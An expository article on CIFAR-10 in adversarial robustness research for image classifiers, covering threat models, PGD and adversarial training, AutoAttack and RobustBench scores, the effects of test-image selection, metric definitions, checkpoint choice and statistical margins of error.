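# CIFAR-10 in adversarial robustness research: test samples, reference models and perturbation bounds

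## The dataset, the attacker and the measured quantities

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each labelled with one of ten everyday categories, such as cat, ship or truck. Computer scientists at the University of Toronto published it in 2009 for training and comparing image classifiers. It is now the usual benchmark for research on adversarial robustness, which is a classifier's resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. People can hardly see most of these changes, but ordinary neural networks have almost no resistance to them. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, a conventionally trained network labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can shift every colour value by about 3% of its range.

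Researchers have worked on adversarial robustness since 2013 and had written more than 3,000 papers on it by 2021, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021), which introduced the leaderboard. Many of those papers propose defences, most of which failed soon afterwards when other researchers attacked them more carefully.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three motives for measuring robustness, and the motive affects how one should test. The first is security, since somebody may gain from making a spam filter, a malware detector or an ad blocker fail. The second is worst-case testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An adversary who searches for the failure deliberately may find it, and if a strong adversary finds none, that is good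 evidence that the failure won't occur by chance either. The third is comparison with human ability. Classifiers match people on many image tasks, but small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Experiments on CIFAR-10 directly serve worst-case testing and the human comparison, but they serve security only by analogy, because nobody stands to profit from fooling a CIFAR-10 classifier.

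### The images

CIFAR-10's photographs come from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures that researchers at MIT and New York University collected by entering every non-abstract English noun in the lexical database WordNet into web search engines. They shrank the pictures to 32×32 pixels and used the search terms as rough labels, which were often wrong. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how the Toronto group corrected the labels. The group paid students to look through all the pictures found under each class name and its narrower terms, such as cargo ship and frigate for ship, and remove those that did not belong. Students could keep a picture if the class name was a likely answer to what it showed, if it looked like a photograph, and if it had only one prominent object of the class. Unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects were welcome.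 The group instructed students that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly excluding one. It then checked every label itself and removed duplicates by comparing pixel values, though some errors and near-copies remained. The group named the dataset after its funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The creators of Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because of offensive labels and pictures, but CIFAR-10, which has its own labels, remains in use.

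The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 images each. Krizhevsky's official page for the collection, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, specifies 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1, so they write the size of a permitted change as a fraction such as 8/255.

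CIFAR-10 falls between two other standard datasets, MNIST and ImageNet, in difficulty and in the computation it requires. MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is too easy. When Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to resist attack, their MNIST network still classified 89.3% of the test digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried, even though the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% correctly under a far tighter limit. ImageNet, with over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, takes a lot of computation to test on, because an attack has to run the network many times for every image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*,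 attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each deterministic model but only 1,000 images for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is hard enough to separate good models from bad and small enough for a modest laboratory to test in full. Researchers also keep using it because a new method needs older results to compare with. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, against 38 for CIFAR-100 (a sister set with 100 classes) and 30 for ImageNet.

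### The attacker

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or develops the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers. Researchers test most CIFAR-10 defences against white-box attacks. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. A model that truly withstands an attacker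 with full knowledge also withstands one with less.

What remains is the permitted change. Write x for an image, y for its correct label and f(x) for the label that the model assigns. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where D is some measure of distance and ε, the perturbation bound, is the largest distance allowed. Some authors add that the model must have classified the original x correctly. The definition rests on an assumption: that a change smaller than ε leaves the true class as it was, so that a new answer from the model must be a mistake.

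For CIFAR-10 the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm of the difference, which is simply the largest change to any single value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, with i running over the 3,072 values.

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is the set of all images whose ℓ∞ distance from x is at most ε. At the customary ε = 8/255, a stored value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values by this much at once. The ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, cut off where a value would fall below 0 or rise above 255. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 bound, a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

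Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models of this kind are highly limited and do not match real attackers well. They defend their use because a model that fails within such a small, well-defined region will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, though success within the region does not guarantee robustness outside it.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

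To find an adversarial example, an attacker needs a way to search the ball. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it uses the same machinery that trains networks. A network has parameters θ, and a loss L(θ, x, y) that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is that probability. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss. The attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise it:

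xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss responds to a tiny increase in each of the 3,072 values. The function sgn keeps only the sign, +1 or −1, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the image to the permitted region by clipping any value that is more than ε from the original. With α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a value that starts at 100 and moves upwards at every step reaches 108 after four steps and stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The attack usually begins from a random point in the ball. A single step of size ε from the original image is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack.

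Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, which still underlies most robust models:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~𝒟 [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

𝒟 is the distribution of images and labels, E the average over it, δ the perturbation, and S the set of permitted perturbations, here those with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst permitted change to a given image. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters θ for which even that change does little harm. Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD on every image, then updates θ as if the altered images were the training data.

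Neither half of the min-max problem can be solved exactly for a neural network. Danskin's theorem justifies updating θ at the worst-case image, but it assumes smooth functions and true maxima, and neither condition holds for real networks. The argument for the method is therefore mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained with their method, but not for many other defences.

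"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a CIFAR-10 network trained against seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. With the model and bound fixed, accuracy varied with the strength of the attack: 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

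### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and smallest distance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point in the permitted region. That region includes the unaltered image, so any image the model misclassifies without perturbation counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Papers on attacks often report an attack success rate instead, which usually excludes those images.

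A different approach fixes no bound and asks how far the attacker has to go. The smallest adversarial distance of an image is

d(x) = min { D(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ y },

and authors report its mean or median over the test set. The two measures are closely related, because robust accuracy at a bound ε is the share of images with d(x) greater than ε. Someone who knows d(x) for every image can read off the robust accuracy at any bound. The reverse does not work: a robust accuracy of 50% at 8/255 leaves open whether the surviving images would fall at 9/255 or hold out to 20/255.

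Nobody can compute the true values of these quantities for a network of useful size. Even if the attacker may use only whole-number pixel values, each of the 3,072 values can take 17 settings at ε = 8 (fewer near black or white), which gives 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, candidate images around one photograph. Better algorithms do not remove the difficulty in general, because the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers run attacks instead. Suppose that B of N test images have an adversarial example somewhere in the ball and that an attack succeeds on A of them. A cannot be larger than B, because every success produces a real adversarial example. The measured robust accuracy, 1 − A/N, is therefore an upper bound on the true one, 1 − B/N. Adding more attacks can increase A and bring the measured figure closer to the true one,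 but no finite list of failed attacks proves that the remaining N − A images are safe.

Certified methods prove that certain images have no adversarial example within the bound, which gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. This limit is often very loose, but it occasionally comes close to the upper limit given by attacks. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies within that range of 0.4 percentage points. Its clean accuracy, however, is only 44.73%.

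### AutoAttack

Since a weak attack flatters the model, authors who choose and tune their own attacks can overstate their defences without meaning to. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to take those choices away. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes each time from the best point so far, for 100 steps in all.
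- Targeted APGD aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss is the gap between the network's scores for the correct and the target class, divided by the spread among its top scores, so a network cannot blunt the attack merely by multiplying all its scores by a large constant.
- Targeted FAB looks for the nearest point at which the network switches to a wrong class, and succeeds if that point lies within ε.
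- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help, and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

The scores of individual models show why four attacks are used. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 for the first two models and an almost identical 0.031 for the last.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Earlier reported |
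|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues, released network) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point. On the interpolation model, the attack with the ordinary loss fails on about half of the images that AutoAttack breaks. On the last model, FAB does not lower accuracy from its clean value of 79.28%, while the attack without gradients does best. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but are hard to find with gradient-based search. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models on several datasets and measured lower robust accuracy than the original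 papers reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. For thirteen models, their figure was more than ten points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

RobustBench turned this test into a public ranking. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, with fixed bounds for CIFAR-10 of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, which saves time without changing what counts as a success. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model; without the copy, the maintainers mark the result as unverified. They also mark models trained on extra data. Many of the networks are free to download from RobustBench's Model Zoo, which has made them convenient reference models for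 later work.

The benchmark excludes three kinds of model. The first has zero gradients almost everywhere, for instance because it rounds its inputs to a few levels, so gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. The second contains a random component, so its output for the same image can differ between runs. This makes robust accuracy harder to define, and the noise weakens standard attacks. The third solves an optimisation problem for every input, and computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test handles them reliably. They admit that the exclusions may bias the ranking. Because the benchmark excludes these kinds of model, a defence's absence from the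 list is not evidence that it is weak.

For models that do qualify, AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The software prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level that the gradient-based attacks reached. The k-Winners-Take-All model prompted this rule, because restarting Square Attack 30 times cut its robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated, including results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. It lists this figure in a separate column.

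In April 2026 the top ℓ∞ entry for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024 and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The 2018 network released by Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The Bartoldson model appears to have remained first since April. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first, and in July Bunzel found no entry published after 2024.

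Bunzel nevertheless names a different model as the most robust. This model adds a filtering step called MeanSparse to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. It ranks second on the leaderboard. An adaptive attack that replaces the filtering step with a smoother approximation when computing gradients lowered its score to 73.10%, just below that of the network without the filter.

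## Which test images are attacked

The AutoAttack scores on RobustBench cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Many papers attack fewer images, and the rules for choosing them vary. A rule can make the task easier or harder depending on which images it selects. It also determines whether images misclassified before any attack count against the model, and this can change which of two models looks more robust.

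### Selection rules

Attacking the whole test set removes the need to select images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) did this when they re-examined published CIFAR-10 defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, but they used only 1,000 random images for ImageNet.

Authors who use fewer images often do so to save computation, a serious concern in randomized smoothing. This certified method adds random noise to many copies of an image, lets the network classify each copy, and takes the most common answer. The larger the majority, the larger the ℓ2 distance within which the answer almost certainly cannot change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses 100,000 noisy copies per image, so certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set with that many copies takes a billion runs of the network. *Hierarchical Randomized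 Smoothing* (2023) certifies only 1,000 randomly drawn images, giving running time as the reason. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses every twentieth image and cites the protocol of Cohen and colleagues.

Other researchers use the first images in the test file. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000. VNN-COMP, a competition between programs that try to prove a network has no adversarial example near a given image, has used the first 100. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the organisers then rejected, for each network, the images it misclassified.

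Papers on attacks often discard misclassified images too, because the model already gets them wrong without an attack. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) presents an attack that uses only the model's predicted label, and tests it on 1,000 correctly classified images, drawn at random in equal numbers from the ten classes. The strictest filter keeps only images that all the compared models classify correctly. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) applies this filter to seven ImageNet models in a study of transfer attacks. Without it, an attack could seem to transfer to a model that had already misclassified the original image.

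| Rule | Example | Images | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | Athalye and colleagues | 10,000 | Directly comparable with other full-set results |
| First n images | Carlini and Wagner | 1,000 | Anyone can repeat it from n alone |
| Random draw | *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* | 1,000 | Representative on average, but repeatable only with the list or random seed |
| Every k-th image | *Estimating the Robustness Radius* | 500 | Repeatable from k and the starting position |
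| Correctly classified only | VNN-COMP 2021 | at most 100 per network | Hides clean errors, and each network gets its own set |
| Correct for all models | Ozbulak and colleagues (ImageNet) | 19,025 | One set for all models, made up of easier images |
| Equal numbers per class | *HopSkipJumpAttack* | 1,000 | Among correct images, gives extra weight to classes with many clean errors |

A paper's description of its rule is not always accurate. Cohen and colleagues write that they certified the full CIFAR-10 test set, but *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) points out that their released code uses 500 images, which fits the every-twentieth rule. The later paper had itself certified only 200 images, and its figures for the older method were lower than the published ones. It therefore reports results for the same trained models on 200, 500 and 10,000 images. In all twelve combinations of method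 and noise level, clean accuracy was 1.8 to 6.6 percentage points lower on the 200 images than on the full set. At the lowest noise level, the order of the two best methods also changed. The older method with retuned training led the new one by 79.0% to 78.5% on 200 images and trailed it by 82.7% to 83.4% on the full set. Differences this small between methods may be chance, but the shift of several points between subsets is large enough to distort a comparison with numbers copied from another paper.

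### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Suppose that a model classifies K of N test images correctly and that an untargeted attack breaks M of those K. The attack success rate is M/K. The robust accuracy is (K − M)/N, which equals K/N × (1 − M/K), so

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The released network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. AutoAttack breaks 4,310 of the 8,714 images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, a success rate of 49.5%. Dividing by all 10,000 images gives 43.1%, and also counting the 1,286 initial errors as successes gives 56.0%. Readers can't tell which of these rates a paper reports unless it states how the rate was calculated. Carlini and colleagues mention another definition, in which any change in the model's answer counts as an adversarial example. Under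 that definition, an attack that turns a wrong answer into the right one adds to the success rate.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate rank attacks on a single model in the same order, because the model's clean accuracy is fixed. They can rank models differently, as they do for two entries on the RobustBench leaderboard. One is MixedNUTS, which combines an accurate ordinary network with a robust one. The other is a WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million additional synthetic images.

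| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct images | Of these, broken | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 9,519 | 2,548 | 26.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 8,874 | 2,264 | 25.5% |

MixedNUTS has 3.6 points higher robust accuracy than the model it is compared with, but attacks succeed more often on the images it classifies correctly. It classifies 645 more images correctly without an attack and 361 more under attack. The second gain is 56% of the first, while 74% of the other model's correctly classified images survive the attack. Many of the additional images are probably ambiguous or unusual ones that MixedNUTS gets right only narrowly, so a small change is enough to cause an error. An attack success rate computed only over correctly classified images makes a model look worse for getting such images right. In the extreme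 case, a program that answers "cat" for every image has an attack success rate of zero, because no change to the image can alter its answer, but its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

Robust accuracy is therefore the better measure for comparing models, and the success rate is suited to comparing attacks on one model. Success rates can have different denominators even when every model is given the same images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), for example, compares 18 ImageNet models on a common set of 1,000 images but excludes the images each model misclassifies. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does the same on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and notes that the counted images may differ between models. A reader can convert such rates to robust accuracy with the formula above if the paper also gives clean accuracy on the same images. For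 a sample like the one in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the conversion requires a separate clean accuracy and success rate for each class, because the sample has equal numbers of correctly classified images per class instead of their natural proportions.

Keeping only the images that all models classify correctly gives equal denominators, but each model's result then depends on which other models are in the comparison. Their clean accuracies imply that MixedNUTS and the WideResNet-70-16 both classify at least 8,393 of the same images correctly. If the comparison also included the small certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy, at most 4,473 images would remain, and the scores of the other two would probably rise without any change to either model. In the ImageNet study, the filter left 38% of the validation set. Ozbulak and colleagues accept this and describe their study as a best-case analysis.

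### The choice of target class

On CIFAR-10, a targeted attack can aim at any of nine wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner define three ways of choosing one. In their average case, the target is a random wrong class. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the easiest one to reach, and in the worst case the hardest.

The choice of target class can change the attack success rate from 0% to 100%. If exactly three of the nine wrong classes are reachable within the permitted bound on every image, the success rate is 100% with the easiest target, 33% with a random target and 0% with the hardest. Robust accuracy corresponds to the easiest target, because a model fails on an image if any wrong class is reachable.

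Carlini and Wagner measured the three cases on a small, naturally trained CIFAR-10 network with 80% clean accuracy. They set no bound and recorded how large a change each attack needed, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ0 distance in the table is the number of pixels changed. Iterative gradient sign closely resembles PGD, and the fast gradient sign method takes a single step.

| Attack and distance | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
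|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Iterative gradient sign, ℓ∞ | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ | 0.015 (99% success) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

The first four attacks always succeeded, though the hardest target required two to four times as much change as the easiest. Even so, their mean ℓ∞ distances stay below the customary bound of 8/255, or 0.031, so the choice of target would make little difference at that bound for a strong attack on an undefended network. For the single-step attack, success depends almost entirely on the target. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that the targeted single-step attack also did poorly on ImageNet, succeeding on fewer than 3% of images at every setting and doing worse as the bound grew. A larger bound still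 allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the decline reflects a weakness of the attack.

When an attack aims for the easiest target, an image that the network already misclassifies needs no change. Carlini and Wagner point out that at 80% accuracy this applies to a fifth of the images. If their average ℓ2 distance of 0.17 for the easiest target counts these images as zeros, the average over correctly classified images is about 0.21. On ImageNet, they avoided this problem by attacking only correctly classified images.

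The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on whether a paper is testing an attack or a defence. Athalye and colleagues regard targeted attacks as the more meaningful test of an attack, because they are harder to carry out. Untargeted attacks are the harder test of a defence, because it must resist every wrong label rather than just one, so testing it only against random targets makes it look more robust than it is.

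Small procedural details can also change a result. When an attack on a random target failed, Ozbulak and colleagues picked another class and tried again, up to five times, to avoid unusually difficult pairs of image and target. In the imaginary model above, trying five different random targets would raise the success rate from 33% to 95%. Targets also vary in difficulty on CIFAR-10. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) tested 500 random images without a target and 300 with targets, and found that dogs and cats were an especially vulnerable pair in both kinds of attack.

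An untargeted attack sometimes succeeds less often than a targeted one, although in principle it should succeed at least as often. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right answer, whereas targeted ones raise its confidence in a chosen wrong answer, and the two searches can take different paths. They recommend trying both. An evaluation of untargeted robustness may therefore run targeted attacks on all nine wrong classes, as AutoAttack does.

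### Subsets that depend on the outcome

Leaving out misclassified images already selects images by the model's own results. This does little harm if the clean accuracy is known, because multiplying it by the robust accuracy on the remaining images gives the robust accuracy on the full set. Selecting images by how the attack or the defence performed on them does much more harm.

Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) showed in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* how much the choice of test images can affect results. They took the 39,156 ImageNet validation images that a standard network classified correctly, attacked them with PGD, and then applied three ordinary image-smoothing filters as defenses. One of these, anisotropic diffusion, restored the right answer for 72.2% of the attacked images. Then, for each filter, they sorted the correctly classified images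 by the network's confidence and kept a subset of more than 20,000 with high confidence. Every filter scored 100% on its own subset, while the other two scored between 88.5% and 93.8% on it. Any of the three could therefore have appeared clearly best on a test set twice the size of CIFAR-10's.

The experiment used ImageNet, but favorable images can be selected from CIFAR-10 in the same way. A model with a robust accuracy of 44.04% withstands the attack on 4,404 of the 10,000 test images, so a paper that reports on 1,000 or fewer, as many do, could draw them all from that group and show a robust accuracy of 100%. Tang and colleagues conclude that their findings may cast doubt on earlier results from small or unpublished sets of images. Researchers can guard against biased selection by fixing the selection rule before running the attack and publishing the positions of the chosen images in the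 test file.

Researchers sometimes select images by outcome on purpose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 benchmark for verifying vision transformers, which are difficult to analyse. Its designers removed every image on which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example within 1/255. They also removed the images that a basic verification method could already prove safe, then kept 100 of the rest at random for each network. The filter helps rank verification programs, because images that every program can settle don't separate good programs from bad ones. But the share of the remaining images that a program proves safe doesn't measure the network's robust accuracy, because the filter removed both clear failures and clear successes. The designers also note that, with hardly any adversarial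 examples left, the benchmark may fail to expose a faulty program that declares unsafe images safe. In a companion benchmark on CIFAR-100, they kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch such errors.

The average number of queries over successful attacks depends on which images an attack succeeds on. *Square Attack* (2019) reports this average for correctly classified images. On one ImageNet network with an ℓ2 bound, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and a competing attack, SimBA-DCT, averaged 651. But Square Attack failed on only 7.1% of images, while SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5%, so Square Attack's average included many difficult images that SimBA-DCT's left out. On the images where all three attacks in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

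### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Outcome-dependent selection can also enter through the choice of model, because researchers save copies of a network during training, known as checkpoints, and later decide which one to report. In ordinary training, the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy, under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned reduction of the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this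 robust overfitting. They also observed it on three other datasets and under ℓ2 bounds, where the CIFAR-10 error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

A difference of eight points is larger than the improvement from many new training methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust error, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which researchers generally considered a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues found that this result relied on an early checkpoint with the best score on the test set. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, with the same architecture, the same attack and a checkpoint chosen in the same way, reached a robust error of 42.3%. The apparent advantage of TRADES had come from comparing its best checkpoint with a much later one of the older method. The AutoAttack scores on RobustBench are roughly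 consistent with this. TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and the network from Rice and colleagues has 53.42%, although the latter is wider.

Choosing the checkpoint by its test score is a mistake, even when everyone does it, because the same images are then used to both select and evaluate the model. Rice and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, attacked these during training, and picked the checkpoint that did best on them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the best test score. Selecting on the test set therefore lowered the reported error by only 0.2 points in this experiment, far less than the difference between an early and a late checkpoint.

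Choosing a checkpoint by its test error may lower the reported error more when training is erratic. Rice and colleagues also trained a network with additional images labelled by another classifier. Its robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five passes through the training data but varied by several percentage points between passes. The 40.2% they highlight is the lowest test error at any point in training. They might have found an equally good checkpoint with a validation set, but they report that check only for the plain method.

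## How many test images a result needs

Even with a fair rule for choosing test images, the result has some error due to chance, because some random samples contain more easy images than others. The likely size of this error depends only on the number of images and the robust accuracy, so readers can calculate it for any paper that gives both.

### The standard error

Suppose that a model withstands an attack on a share p of all images of some kind, and that a researcher tests n of them at random. Give each image a score of 1 if the model withstands the attack and 0 if it does not. The average score is p, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from p, is

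p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · (0 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n scores has a variance of n · p(1 − p). Robust accuracy is this sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of p. This distance is called the 95% margin. At p = 0.70 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points and the margin is 2.8 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many images, and a margin of one point requires about 8,000.

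| Images attacked | 95% margin for new images | 95% margin for the full test set's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±8.9 points |
| 512 | ±4.0 | ±3.9 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±2.7 |
| 2,500 | ±1.8 | ±1.6 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | 0 |

A researcher who attacks 1,000 images may want to estimate the score on all 10,000, for instance to compare it with a leaderboard entry. The sample already includes a tenth of those images, so only the results on the other nine tenths are uncertain. The usual standard error is therefore multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is 10,000 and n is the number of images attacked. It reaches zero when the sample is the whole test set.

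A score on the full test set has a margin of error of 0.9 points as an estimate of how the model would do on new photographs of the same kind, because the test set is only a sample of such photographs. The top entry on RobustBench scores 73.71%, which is exact for the test set under the attack used but approximate for new images.

Neither margin accounts for errors caused by a weak attack, differences between training runs or a different kind of image. Testing more images does not reduce these errors.

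### Comparing two models on the same images

The leaderboard's fourth entry, a modified WideResNet-70-16, has a robust accuracy of 71.07%, which is 2.64 points below the first. Suppose that these figures are the true rates and that a researcher tests each model on its own random sample of 1,000 images. The variances of the two scores add up, and the standard error of the difference is

√((0.7371 × 0.2629 + 0.7107 × 0.2893)/1,000) = 2.0 points.

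The margin is 3.9 points, more than the gap itself.

If both models face the same images, much of this error cancels out, because a sample with many easy images raises both scores. Let b be the share of images that only the first model classifies correctly under attack, and c the share that only the second does. The difference in robust accuracy is b − c, and the images on which both succeed or both fail contribute nothing to it. Scoring each image +1, −1 or 0 in this way gives a standard error of

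√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n),

which depends mainly on b + c, the rate at which the models disagree.

The leaderboard lists only total scores, so any disagreement rate for these two models is an assumption. An experiment on older models gives a plausible range. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) used a version of APGD to attack 17 robust CIFAR-10 models separately on all 10,000 test images. All 17 models were right on 3,319 images and all 17 were wrong on 2,471. They disagreed on the other 4,210. Two models therefore disagreed, on average, on between 5% and 22% of the test images. The average would be 5% if only one model differed from the rest on each of the 4,210 images, and 22% if the models split 8 against 9 on each, since that split separates 72 of the 136 possible pairs. If the errors of the two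 leaderboard models were unrelated, they would disagree on about 40% of images.

| Test of 73.71% against 71.07% | Margin, 1,000 images | Margin, 10,000 images | Chance that 1,000 images reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | ±3.9 points | ±1.2 points | 9% |
| Same images, 20% disagreement | ±2.8 | ±0.9 | 3% |
| Same images, 10% disagreement | ±2.0 | ±0.6 | under 1% |

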